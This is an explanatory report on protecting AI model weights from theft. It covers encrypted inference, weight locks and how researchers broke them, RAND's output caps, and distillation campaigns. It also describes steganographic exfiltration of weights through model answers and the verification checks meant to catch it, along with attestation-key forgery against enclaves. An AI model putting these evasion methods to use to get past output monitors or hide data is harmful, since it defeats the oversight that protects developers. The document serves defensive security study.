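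In principle this suits rate-limited keys very well. The owner would encrypt the weights once and keep the decryption key on the key server. Any machine could then run the model, but its output would be encrypted, so even a thief with all the files and hardware would need the server to decrypt each token.

The thief could also cheat by sending the server pieces of the encrypted weights instead of encrypted answers. The server can't easily distinguish them, because all encrypted data looks random. With common settings, one encrypted block holds up to 32,768 numbers, so a model with a trillion weights would take about 30 million decryptions, or about a month at a million a day. The server could make this far slower by returning only the chosen token instead of all the numbers in the block.

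Most published systems for language models encrypt the user's prompt to hide it from the company that runs the model, and leave the weights readable on the company's machine. These systems don't protect the weights from a thief on that machine, but they show how slow it is to compute on encrypted data. Encrypting the weights as well would make it even slower.

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B under encryption on a graphics processor and took just under 100 seconds per token. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes almost 14 hours. The unencrypted 32-billion-parameter model in the CryptoTensors tests produced about 43 tokens a second, so the encrypted model took roughly 4,000 times as long per token despite being a quarter of the size. The two tests used different hardware.

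Most of the time is spent on a step called bootstrapping. Every multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, and bootstrapping restores it. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports that one bootstrapping step took 0.37 seconds on an Nvidia H100, and that GPT-2 small, a far weaker model than Llama-3-8B, needed 1,072 of them to produce a single token. Each token took 544 seconds, down from 4,715 before the researchers optimised the process. Reading the prompt took another 4,630 seconds.

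Using more graphics processors speeds up the processing of encrypted prompts. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B in 21.6 seconds on eight graphics processors, compared with 85.3 seconds on one. These times don't include generating the answer.

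## Locks built into the weights themselves

Homomorphic encryption is too slow, and a split model has to contact a server for every token. Some researchers have tried a lower-overhead approach, altering the weights so that a copied file runs badly, slowly or not at all without a secret. If this worked, a stolen file would be of little use even on a machine that the thief fully controlled and that had no enclave.

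### Two games for a thief

Cryptographers often define security as a game that an attacker tries to win. A scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power almost always loses. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines such games for schemes that alter weights, because most published schemes came with experiments but no proofs.

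In the weight-recovery game, the attacker gets the altered weights and wins by recovering the originals or a close approximation. In the efficient-inference game, the attacker gets the altered weights and a prompt, and must produce the model's answer with less computation than the altered model needs. This game is meant for schemes that deliberately slow a model down. An attacker might win it by compressing the altered model, without learning the original weights.

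Yang and colleagues warn that security in the recovery game gives little protection by itself, because a thief wants a working model and doesn't care about the exact weights. In both games, the attacker has the file and works on it without a server, so there are no requests to limit.

They then broke TaylorMLP, a scheme published in 2024. TaylorMLP replaces some of the weights in each layer with the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a function by adding up powers of its input. The altered model gives nearly the same answers but runs up to eight times more slowly, which in effect limits the rate of use without a server. An owner could give this version away and charge for the fast original.

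The researchers attacked six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. Attacking the largest model took less than ten minutes on a 20-core computer with no graphics processor and cost about $0.22. TaylorMLP uses no secret key, so the released file contained everything the attack needed.

Strictly, this attack doesn't win the efficient-inference game, which counts all of the attack's computing against a single answer. Ten minutes of computing is probably more than one slow answer would take. But a thief only has to run the attack once to get every later answer at full speed.

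Even if a thief could not remove the slowdown, it would be a modest obstacle. A thief who rents eight times as much hardware gets as many answers a day as they would without the slowdown. At RAND's estimated price for computing power, a thousand tokens would still cost under four cents.

The owner also can't repair the lock on copies of the weights that have already been released, whereas a key server's operator can tighten its rules when somebody finds a flaw. This is a good reason to ask for a proof of the lock's security before release, ideally one showing that breaking it would require solving a problem that cryptographers have long failed to solve.

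### Leaving out the largest 5%

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock called AdaLoc that removes part of the model. For each neuron (a unit that combines its inputs using its own set of weights), the owner adds up the weights, ignoring minus signs. A neuron with weights 3, −4 and 1 scores 8. In each layer, the owner takes the weights of the 5% of neurons with the highest scores, stores them separately as the key, and writes zeros in their place. An authorised user unlocks the model by writing the weights back.

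AdaLoc is designed to keep a model locked when its owner updates it. Owners often fine-tune a model after releasing it, which can accidentally undo the lock. In tests of three earlier schemes, fine-tuning a locked image classifier on a new task raised its accuracy without the key to between 76% and 93%. With AdaLoc, the owner updates the model by changing only the values in the key, so the locked file stays the same and remains useless without the key.

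Wang and colleagues tested this on standard sets of small pictures, two with 10 categories and one with 100:

| Test set | Random guessing | With the key | Without the key | Without the key, after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10% | 92.60% | 10.01% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 10% | 91.26% | 10.00% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 1% | 88.88% | 1.02% | 6.1% |

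The last column gives the best result of an attacker who fine-tuned the locked model on up to 20% of the training data. These figures are suspiciously low. For CIFAR-10, 20% of the data is 10,000 pictures, and an ordinary network trained from scratch on that many would normally get well over half the answers right. The attacker would therefore have done better without the stolen weights, which suggests that the low figures result from weak fine-tuning rather than a strong lock.

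Wang and colleagues also cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network. That estimate offers little assurance if the thief can train replacements for the missing neurons. The gaps show up as zeros, so the thief knows where they are, and also knows that the missing neurons were the largest in their layers. Wang and colleagues do not analyze attackers who exploit this selection rule. They also tested only models that classify pictures or text, and they say that the keys for models that generate text may be less stable.

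Some of the tests started from public weights, and the owner changed only the key, so a thief with the locked file had little more than a damaged copy of a public model. A frontier developer would be in a worse position, because the 95% of the weights left in the file would be its own expensive work.

The key is also large. For the 500-gigabyte model in the earlier example, 5% would be 25 gigabytes, while the secure memory on many devices is only about 10 megabytes. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the key in an enclave, so on a customer's machine the lock depends on the enclave's security. As with an ordinary data key, a thief who extracts the key once can keep a complete model.

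### A key that nudges the activations

*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) leaves all the weights in the file but trains the model to run with a small disturbance in its activations. The disturbance comes from a key, and the model is supposed to work only if that key belongs to a secret family of keys.

The owner defines the family of keys with a few secret rows of numbers. Each key is a random mixture of these rows. Suppose there are two rows, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Twice the first minus the second gives the key (2, −1, 1). In every key made this way, the third number is the sum of the other two, so (2, −1, 0) is a wrong key. SpanKey typically uses 8 or 16 rows, each hundreds or thousands of numbers long, so a key picked at random almost never belongs to the family.

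In the version Yan tested most, the program multiplies each activation by

1 + γ × tanh(k)

where k is the matching number in the key, tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1, and γ sets the strength. At γ = 0.5, the key can shrink or enlarge an activation by up to half.

Training with correct keys alone doesn't produce a lock, because the model learns to ignore the disturbance. On CIFAR-10 it scored 90.4% with a correct key and 90.1% with a wrong one. Yan therefore added a "reject" category and trained the model to output it whenever the key was wrong. Accuracy was then 90.3% with a correct key and 0% with a wrong one.

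The method also worked on small language models. Qwen2.5-0.5B judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with 94.5% accuracy and rejected every input that came with a wrong key. When generating text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 14 with a correct key and nearly 40,000 with a wrong one. Yan directly trained the model to make nearly random predictions without the key.

Yan states that the security analysis "makes no cryptographic claims". It assumes that an attacker can make only a limited number of queries through an identified account, because unlimited queries could let them estimate the secret family. That assumption doesn't hold for a thief who has the weights.

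The keys would also be poorly suited to rationing because they aren't tied to a particular input. In Yan's test, a single correct key gave 99.2% accuracy on a whole set of handwritten digits.

A thief may not need even one key. Yan simulated a thief who had the weights of the digit classifier but no key and no knowledge of how it worked. The unmodified model rejected 99.2% of inputs. The thief then removed the "reject" category and retrained the model on 50 labelled digits, about five of each. This restored accuracy to 97.9%, compared with 64.8% for a new model trained on the same 50. Retraining only the final layer worked equally well, because the earlier layers still contained what the model had learned about digits.

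Handwritten digits are an easy task, and Yan didn't try the attack on the language models. But the result fits the design, because nothing is missing from a SpanKey file. The thief only has to teach the model to stop refusing, which takes far less data than teaching it the task.

### Permission for every prompt

A lock could ask for a new secret each time somebody uses the model. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose this for models that are "open-access, monetizable, and loyal". Anyone could download such a model and run it on their own machine, the owner could charge for each use, and the model would work only as the owner permitted. The proposal began as a research paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency, and it is mainly about selling models. But it would also be useful against theft:

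1. The user hashes the prompt and sends the hash to the owner.
2. If the owner approves, it signs the hash with a secret key and returns the signature as a permission token.
3. The user gives the model the prompt and the token.
4. The model answers properly if the two match, and produces noise if they don't.

Each token works for only one prompt, so a thief can't save it and reuse it. Capping the number of tokens would therefore limit how many prompts the thief can run, as long as step 4 holds on a machine the thief controls.

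The owner sees only the hash, which keeps the user's data private but makes the request hard to judge. The owner can count a customer's prompts or refuse to deal with them. Cheng and colleagues want the permission requirement to enforce safety rules as well as payment, but the owner can't tell from a hash that somebody is asking for help with a weapon.

### Deleting the check

The simplest way to build step 4 is to put a test in front of the model that runs it if the signature is valid and otherwise returns nothing. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily find this test and delete it. The model then runs without a signature, so making signatures impossible to forge doesn't protect it.

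Whenever software checks a lock on the thief's own machine, the thief can run the program one instruction at a time, copy its memory, change something and start again. Nobody counts these attempts, just as nobody counts guesses at a stolen password file. The server can still limit how many tokens it issues, but this has no effect on a thief who has changed the program so that it no longer needs them.

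A token only proves that the owner agreed, and a thief can run the model's arithmetic without that proof. To enforce a rate limit, the server has to supply something that the arithmetic requires and the thief can't compute. In SLIP, for example, the server holds part of each protected layer and computes with it.

Cheng's slides on the proposal, *OML* (2025), describe the aim in similar terms, with the owner keeping a small amount of "critical compute" and releasing the rest. But the slides identify this part as the step that generates permissions. If that step only signs hashes, a thief can still use the model without it.

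The proposal includes several ways to protect the check:

| Method | When it acts | What a thief has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Before an answer, until somebody removes the check | Deliberately confusing code |
| Enclave | Before an answer | The hardware |
| Homomorphic encryption | Before anybody can read the answer | The encryption |
| A mixture of these | Before an answer | The protection on each part |
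| Fingerprints (OML 1.0) | After unauthorised use | The risk of detection and a lost deposit |

Obfuscation rewrites the program to make it hard for people to follow. One idea in Cheng's slides is to spread the result of the check through the model. Many networks apply a function that turns negative numbers into zero. After a failed check, the function would instead turn every number below one into one, and errors would build up from layer to layer. But a thief who works out what the check's result does can permanently set it to "valid". Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break any such scheme eventually, and rate its protection before use as only partial.

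Indistinguishability obfuscation could in theory provide a much stronger lock. It would scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Cheng and colleagues argue that this would make the check inseparable from the model. Their argument seems to have a gap, because they assume that some equivalent program exists from which nobody can remove the check, which is close to what they set out to prove. They don't recommend the method for practical use, because it is far too slow.

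That leaves enclaves and homomorphic encryption as the methods that could reliably enforce permission in advance. Cheng and colleagues considered enclaves unsuitable for large models because graphics processors with enclaves weren't commercially available, although Nvidia's H100 already had this feature. With homomorphic encryption, the owner would decrypt answers only for users with valid tokens, but Cheng and colleagues estimated that the model would run 1,000 to 100,000 times slower.

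Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, called control over models on users' own machines "an uphill struggle". He listed early versions of these locks, including weights that needed a secret key to perform well, but preferred to keep models in the cloud, where the developer can set quotas and withdraw access.

### Catching unauthorised use afterwards

OML 1.0, the version Cheng and colleagues built, detects unauthorised use after it happens instead of blocking it in advance. The owner trains the model to give particular answers to a set of secret questions, called fingerprints. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, pays a deposit and promises to report every use. Testers then send the secret questions to public AI services. If a service gives the secret answer and there is no record of permission for that question, the host loses its deposit.

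Suppose a host fails to report a fraction α of its queries. The chance that n secret questions expose it is

1 − (1 − α)^n

The testers need 44 secret questions to have a 99% chance of catching a host that hides 10% of its traffic, and 459 if it hides 1%. The owner can have far more than that available, since according to Cheng's slides, researchers put 24,576 fingerprints into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without harming its performance. The testers still have to ask them sparingly, because a host that recognises a secret question can filter it out from then on.

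This may work against a company that sells access to the public and wants its deposit back. A thief who runs the model privately never receives the testers' questions and has paid no deposit. Fingerprints might show that a new public service is using a stolen model, which would help in court, but they can't stop the service. Cheng lists the owner's inability to revoke access once a host has the weights as one of the method's weaknesses.

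### A limit on the total number of answers

Even a perfect lock would leak something with each authorised answer, because a thief can train an imitation on the answers. Cheng and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory to estimate how many answers are enough:

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

N is the number of randomly drawn prompts for which the thief has answers. The number d measures how complicated the model's family of functions is, ε is the average squared error the thief will accept, and δ is the chance that the attempt fails. C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, so the formula can't give a value of N for a frontier model. It does show that halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of answers required.

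The owner has to keep each customer below this number to be safe from such an imitation. Staying below it doesn't guarantee safety, because the calculation ignores any help the thief gets from the locked weights. It also ignores the cost of training the imitation, which could be enormous.

N is a lifetime total, whereas a rate limit applies to a day or an hour. If the owner allows R answers a day, the thief reaches N after N/R days, or sooner if several customers pool their answers. To prevent this, the owner would have to stop serving even honest customers once they had used the model for long enough.

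## Limits on how much can leave the protected system

A running model needs its weights in readable form, whether in an enclave, in an accelerator's memory or divided between two machines, unless it computes on encrypted numbers. A thief who reaches the readable weights no longer needs a key but still has to copy them out of the system. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more and an answer only a few kilobytes, so the owner can try to cap outgoing data at a rate that lets answers through but would make copying the weights take years.

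A cap on outgoing data works whichever flaw let the thief in, even if nobody notices the break-in, but it has no effect on a thief who physically removes a disk.

### A data allowance for researchers

RAND included this idea in the numbered security levels it published in 2024. At SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, staff may access the weights only through software that makes copying hard. For everyday use, that software can accept text and return tokens. Researchers need more freedom to run their own programs, which are difficult to check for leaks. For example, a program that outputs one weight looks harmless, but someone can copy the whole model by running it for every weight.

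RAND therefore suggests letting approved researchers run any code on a server with a limited output, for example less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. The server might send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND equates this with about 100 bits a second, but it is about 111 bytes, or 889 bits, a second. Even at that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to send.

RAND also describes a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte per researcher, with a fixed number of accounts, such as 50. One account would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to move a 1-terabyte model. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could move 50 gigabytes a month and finish in 20 months.

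The thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models often work well with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which leaves only a quarter of the data to steal. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises owners to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. At a tenth, the 50 accounts need only two months. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards can shrink the weights much further than is usual for running them.

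The next table applies RAND's example limits to a model of 1 terabyte:

| Limit | Data per year | Time to move 1 terabyte | Time to move a tenth of it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SL3: 400 kilobytes an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3: 1% of the weights a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL3: 1 gigabyte a month, one account | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| SL3: 1 gigabyte a month, 50 accounts | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
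| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

RAND's examples for SL3 are inconsistent. The monthly allowances for 50 researchers add up to 60% of the weights per year, but RAND's suggested limit for all output combined is 1%. An owner who applied the 1% limit to the useful tenth of the weights would have only 1 gigabyte a year for all 50 researchers, or 20 megabytes each.

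Twenty megabytes can hold several thousand pages of text, but it isn't much for a researcher studying a model's internal workings. If a layer produces 4,096 activations per token and each takes two bytes, 20 megabytes holds that layer's activations for about 2,400 tokens. The researcher could use up a year's allowance in an afternoon, unless they did the analysis on the protected server and exported only the results.

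### A cap in the cable

An intruder who takes over a server may be able to switch off a limit in its software. At SL4, RAND therefore wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance through cables that can carry only a limited amount of data. The limit covers every network connection out of the protected system, including the one that carries answers to customers. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year but says that setting the figure accurately needs more research.

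For a 1-terabyte model, 5% a year is about 137 megabytes a day. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that allows 34 million tokens, or about 69,000 answers of 500 tokens each. This would be plenty for many research groups but far too little for a popular public service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that AI services often need to move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres.

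RAND allows an owner to keep copies of the model in several protected systems. To send out 300 gigabytes a day, the owner would need about 2,200 of them, each with its own cap on output. A thief inside one system would need 20 years to move the terabyte out. But the systems would probably all run the same software, so one flaw might let a thief into all of them. The thief could then take a different piece of the model from each and have the whole model in just over three days.

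Rationing key releases has the same difficulty. A thief who controls the whole system can move the model out in the time it takes ordinary traffic to add up to the model's size, no matter how the owner divides up the system.

Under RAND's SL5, research copies of the weights stay on a completely isolated network. Up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave it, counting disks and paper as well as any connection. In this example, that is 12 times the SL4 cap. The cap matters less here than the review process, because several people have to review and approve each transfer and RAND expects transfers to be rare.

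The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some considered it an incredibly useful way to prevent theft, with little disruption to legitimate work. Others thought it wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND doesn't say which systems each side meant, but the arithmetic supports the first group for a model that a few hundred employees use, and the second for a public service with millions of customers.

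### A draft standard without a number

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and security specialists, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated sections of a network, each within a single building or site, rather than processor enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave them.

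The draft gives no figure for this limit. Under Section 3.9, each organisation sets its own, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take longer than a thief would accept. Two developers could therefore follow the draft with very different limits.

Thiergart and colleagues state that the limit assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If a model doesn't meet this condition, the owner needs other protection. They also suggest that the owner can save bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or by combining many results into one before sending them out. A powerful model inside could also send out only the plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out.

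The wider network around the Weight Enclaves also has no outside connection. The draft is mainly for a developer that uses its best model for AI research rather than selling access to the public, so it largely avoids the problem that worried RAND's sceptics.

A cap on outgoing data creates a problem for training at several sites. The sites usually have to exchange updates, and a full update contains about one number for every weight. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes. A cap that stops a thief from moving the weights out also blocks these updates. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted disks or other physical media for transfers this large, and they speculate that sites might exchange updates this way once a day. They list the effect on training as an open question.

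Data carried out on a disk doesn't count towards the bandwidth limit. If the owner moves the weights to another site this way, a complete encrypted copy will be outside the enclosure, and its safety will depend on who can get the key.

### Checking the answers for hidden weights

A public service has to let text out, and a thief who controls its servers can hide the weights in that text. The server might write "big" to signal a one and "large" to signal a zero, and an accomplice with an ordinary customer account would collect the answers. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography. A bandwidth cap applies equally to these answers and ordinary ones.

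Rinberg and colleagues check whether the model would have produced the answers that leave the system. A gateway logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed, a starting value that determines the random choices in the answer. A separate server with a trusted copy of the model recomputes a random sample of the logged answers and compares its tokens with the logged ones.

Suppose the model gives "mat" a probability of 50% as the next token, "sofa" 30% and "floor" 20%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "mat" if the number is below 0.5, "sofa" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "floor" if it is higher. If the seed produces 0.62, the server should write "sofa". If the log shows "floor", there is a fault or somebody has tampered with the answer.

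The recomputation doesn't always match exactly. Processors round their results, and they may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so the probabilities shift slightly. If the random number is 0.49999, an honest server might write either "mat" or "sofa". The checker has to accept both, which lets the thief hide one bit by choosing between them. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of tokens allowed this kind of choice.

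The checker estimates how likely an honest server would be to produce each token and flags the improbable ones. If it accepts n different tokens at a given position, the thief can hide at most log₂ n bits there. Without a checker, the thief could choose any of the 131,072 tokens in a vocabulary of that size and hide 17 bits per token. If the checker accepts two tokens at one position in 50 and one token at every other position, the average is at most 0.02 bits per token.

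Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using 500 real prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, they calculated that a thief trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data, making the theft more than 200 times slower. In their example, a service sends out a terabyte a day, and stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days with the check, compared with about a day without it.

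If a tenth of the weights is enough, as RAND assumes it may be, the 200 days shrink to 20. That is still far more time than a few hours, but the security team needs another way to notice the break-in, because the calculation assumes the thief stays below the checker's threshold.

The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. If these are rates per token, the first means five false alarms in a typical 500-token answer, and the second means one every 20 answers. A large service would get many false alarms at either rate, so its staff would have to look for patterns across users or machines. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to the owner to decide how to combine the alarms.

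Checking takes fairly little computation. The trusted server already has the complete answer and can process all its tokens together, which is several times more efficient than generating them one by one. The server also needs to check only a small sample. At an average of 2 kilobytes per answer, a terabyte a day is 500 million answers. If 1% of them contain hidden data, checking one answer in 5,000 finds about 1,000 of those each day.

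The method works only if the thief cannot change the log, take over the checking server or predict which answers it will sample. The thief must also have no other way to send data, even subtle ones such as varying the delay before each answer. The tests used ordinary conversations, so a thief might weaken the limit by finding prompts that produce unusually many open choices.

The check detects hidden data but stops it from leaving only if the owner holds back each answer until the answer passes. The owner could also slow down any customer or machine with an unusual number of flagged tokens. Rinberg and colleagues say their method can't protect weights by itself. One of them works at Anthropic, which in 2026 chose similar output verification as one of its ambitious security projects.

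### A security module for a whole model

For public services at SL5, RAND proposes the hardware security module mentioned earlier, which would hold the weights themselves. The module could only run or fine-tune the model, so nobody could request the weights from it, however much bandwidth they had. It would have to protect a file billions of times larger than a 32-byte key.

RAND compares this with how organisations protect the master keys used to certify websites' identities. It considers the module far more robust than its other proposals, because even a group of insiders could access the weights only through a few fixed operations.

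Fine-tuning is the harder operation to make safe. The software adjusts the weights to improve the score from a loss function, a formula that measures the model's errors. If researchers could choose any loss function and see the score, they could pick one whose score revealed a weight, then repeat this for the next weight. RAND therefore wants the hardware to restrict the loss functions so that all the requests a module receives in its lifetime can't together reveal the model.

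RAND also asks for a tamper-proof case that meets "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

The design leaves larger questions open. A large model would need several modules, which would have to exchange data quickly and securely. When demand rises, the owner has to copy the weights to new modules, so each module needs a way to send out its weights, and a thief might pose as the module that receives them. RAND doesn't settle whether or how to allow such copying, or how to stop people from working out the weights from the results of inference and fine-tuning.

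Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues ask for some of the same features in accelerators, including tamper protection and memory that the host machine can't read. They write that current products can't prevent composition attacks, in which a thief combines several permitted operations to extract data. One remedy they suggest is to allow only fixed sequences of operations.

### Copying a model through its answers

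Even a perfect module would have to give answers, and a rival can train another model on them, which is called distillation. Developers often use it legitimately to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model. A rival who distils somebody else's model doesn't get its weights and doesn't need a key.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in a joint advisory that Chinese companies were doing this on a large scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had collected billions of tokens from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of requests since at least late 2024.

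A distillation campaign that collects five billion tokens, at four bytes each, takes only 20 gigabytes of data, or 2% of the size of a 1-terabyte model. That much could leave under RAND's SL4 cap in less than five months, even though the same cap would delay the theft of all the weights for 20 years. Checking the outputs wouldn't stop the campaign either, because every answer it collects is a genuine model response.

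The owner can limit each customer's use of the model instead. For SL3, RAND recommends a cap on inferences per credential, and estimates that a cap of 100 tokens a second, for example, would probably delay the theft of the weights by months. This estimate is very cautious for a single credential, since extracting a terabyte at 17 bits per token would take about 150 years. But a customer who ran at that speed all year would collect 3.2 billion tokens, which is on the scale the agencies describe.

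A much lower limit affects honest customers first. Suppose each account may receive 100,000 tokens a day. A programmer using the model to write software may need more than that, and a company with 1,000 accounts can still collect five billion tokens in 50 days.

The agencies say the companies behind the campaigns get around such limits by spreading their requests over the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. The companies also use a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get past country restrictions, and they buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. If a developer blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another.

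A per-account limit doesn't restrict the total number of requests someone can make through many accounts. RAND recommends looking for unusual patterns across all users to detect campaigns that use many false accounts. This is harder when some requests come through a reseller that removes identifying details. The developer would then need help from resellers and cloud providers, or would have to recognise related prompts by their content.

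Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Some of the campaigns try to extract the model's written reasoning, which shows how it reached an answer, so withholding that text removes valuable training material. RAND suggests adding small random changes to the probabilities that some services report for each token, but this does little against a rival who trains only on the text. According to the agencies, the companies collecting the answers also test their quality to detect such countermeasures.

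Brown and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, write that models distilled from answers alone typically perform significantly worse than the original. But the agencies say that distillation greatly shortens development and cuts its cost, so even an imperfect copy can be worth the effort.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could stop a rival from collecting newer models' answers, and its copy would fall behind. But the developer can't take back the answers the rival has already collected, or the model it trained on them.

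## How a thief gets free of the key server

Distillation gives a thief only an imitation of the model. To run the real model without the key server, a thief who has the encrypted file needs to obtain the data key or a plaintext copy of the weights only once.

The thief could trick the server with a false attestation, run an old, flawed program that the server still trusts, find a key or plaintext copy that somebody kept, or store the encrypted file until the encryption can be broken. A rate limit hardly slows most of these attacks, and each needs its own defence.

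### False attestations

A key server checks a signed statement about an enclave because it can't look inside the enclave itself. The check is reliable only if the signing key stays secret. On Intel's server processors, Intel certifies a key on each machine, which is then used to certify the attestation key that signs the statements.

A thief who extracts a machine's certified key can sign any statement. The measurement of the owner's loader isn't secret, so the thief can include it, along with a public key of their own. The signature is valid, so the server encrypts the data key with the thief's public key, and the thief can decrypt it on an ordinary computer with no enclave. If the server accepts any genuine processor of the right type, the thief can buy one and extract its key in private, without needing access to the owner's data centre.

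Three attacks published in 2025 make this realistic. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory, so the attacker needs physical access to a machine. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave technologies, SEV-SNP is AMD's, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive types of memory.

| Attack | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost |
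|---|---|---|---:|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon processors, with DDR4 | An attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Access to protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; all with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program inside an AMD enclave | Under $1,000 |

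Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) is the source for the Intel processor generations. WireTap extracted its key in 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The Hacker News (2025) quotes WireTap's developers as saying that such a key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

*TEE.fail* matters most for model weights because its attack works on recent servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines that had every security update and a fully trusted status. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. The team built its own from second-hand parts and says a hobbyist could do the same.

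Researchers used the extracted keys to pass Nvidia's attestation checks while running programs, including a front end for a language model, on a graphics processor without any protection. They presented an attestation from a graphics processor in a different computer as their own. Requiring a second attestation from the accelerator therefore adds little unless the key server can confirm that both attestations come from the same machine.

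Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all keep the same master key in their enclaves. They read one machine's private key directly from its enclave, rather than forging an attestation again, and used it to obtain the master key for the entire network. An owner who sends the same data key to 200 enclaves takes the same risk, since a thief needs to break into only one of them.

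### Why the makers won't fix it

The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, so somebody watching the memory can recognise repeated values. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers avoided this by changing the encryption at every write, but they could protect only 512 megabytes, which is too little for a large model. Intel gave up this stronger encryption in the server versions so that they could protect up to a terabyte.

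Changing this requires new hardware. Intel has indicated that it can't update the encryption in existing processors, according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel (2025) described WireTap and Battering RAM as outside the scope of its memory encryption and declined to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It added that some newer processors have an integrity mode that protects better against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out a fix for TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP isn't meant to stop physical attacks.

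The makers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre facing ordinary criminals, but less reassuring against a state agency. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says that maintenance staff or a government could get the limited access the attack needs, and that the attack leaves no trace. For a model on a customer's own premises, the makers in effect concede that the attack could work, because the possible thief owns the machine.

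### What a limit buys, and what a list of chips buys

A rate limit delays a forger until the next release. In the earlier example, the owner needs ten key releases a day and sets the cap at 15. If the server spaces the releases evenly, one becomes available every 96 minutes, and a single release is enough to decrypt the whole model. If the server enforces only a daily total, the forger may not have to wait at all.

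A daily check of the release log would reveal the forged request, but only after the server had released the key. To prevent the theft, the server has to match each request with a planned start before it releases the key.

The owner can also restrict key releases to particular chips. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) describes a system where an organisation issues a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it controls. After the ordinary attestation check, the server compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the certificate. An attestation key stolen from a processor bought elsewhere fails this comparison, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that processor.

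The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype. The organisation can also withdraw a machine's certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Intel has a similar system for its own processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud providers.

A thief now has to attack one of the owner's machines, which is much harder than buying a second-hand server. But Sakurai assumes that no attacker can physically reach those machines. A bribed technician can, and so can a customer with an approved machine on site, and either could steal a key that belongs to a chip on the list.

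### A forgery without physical access

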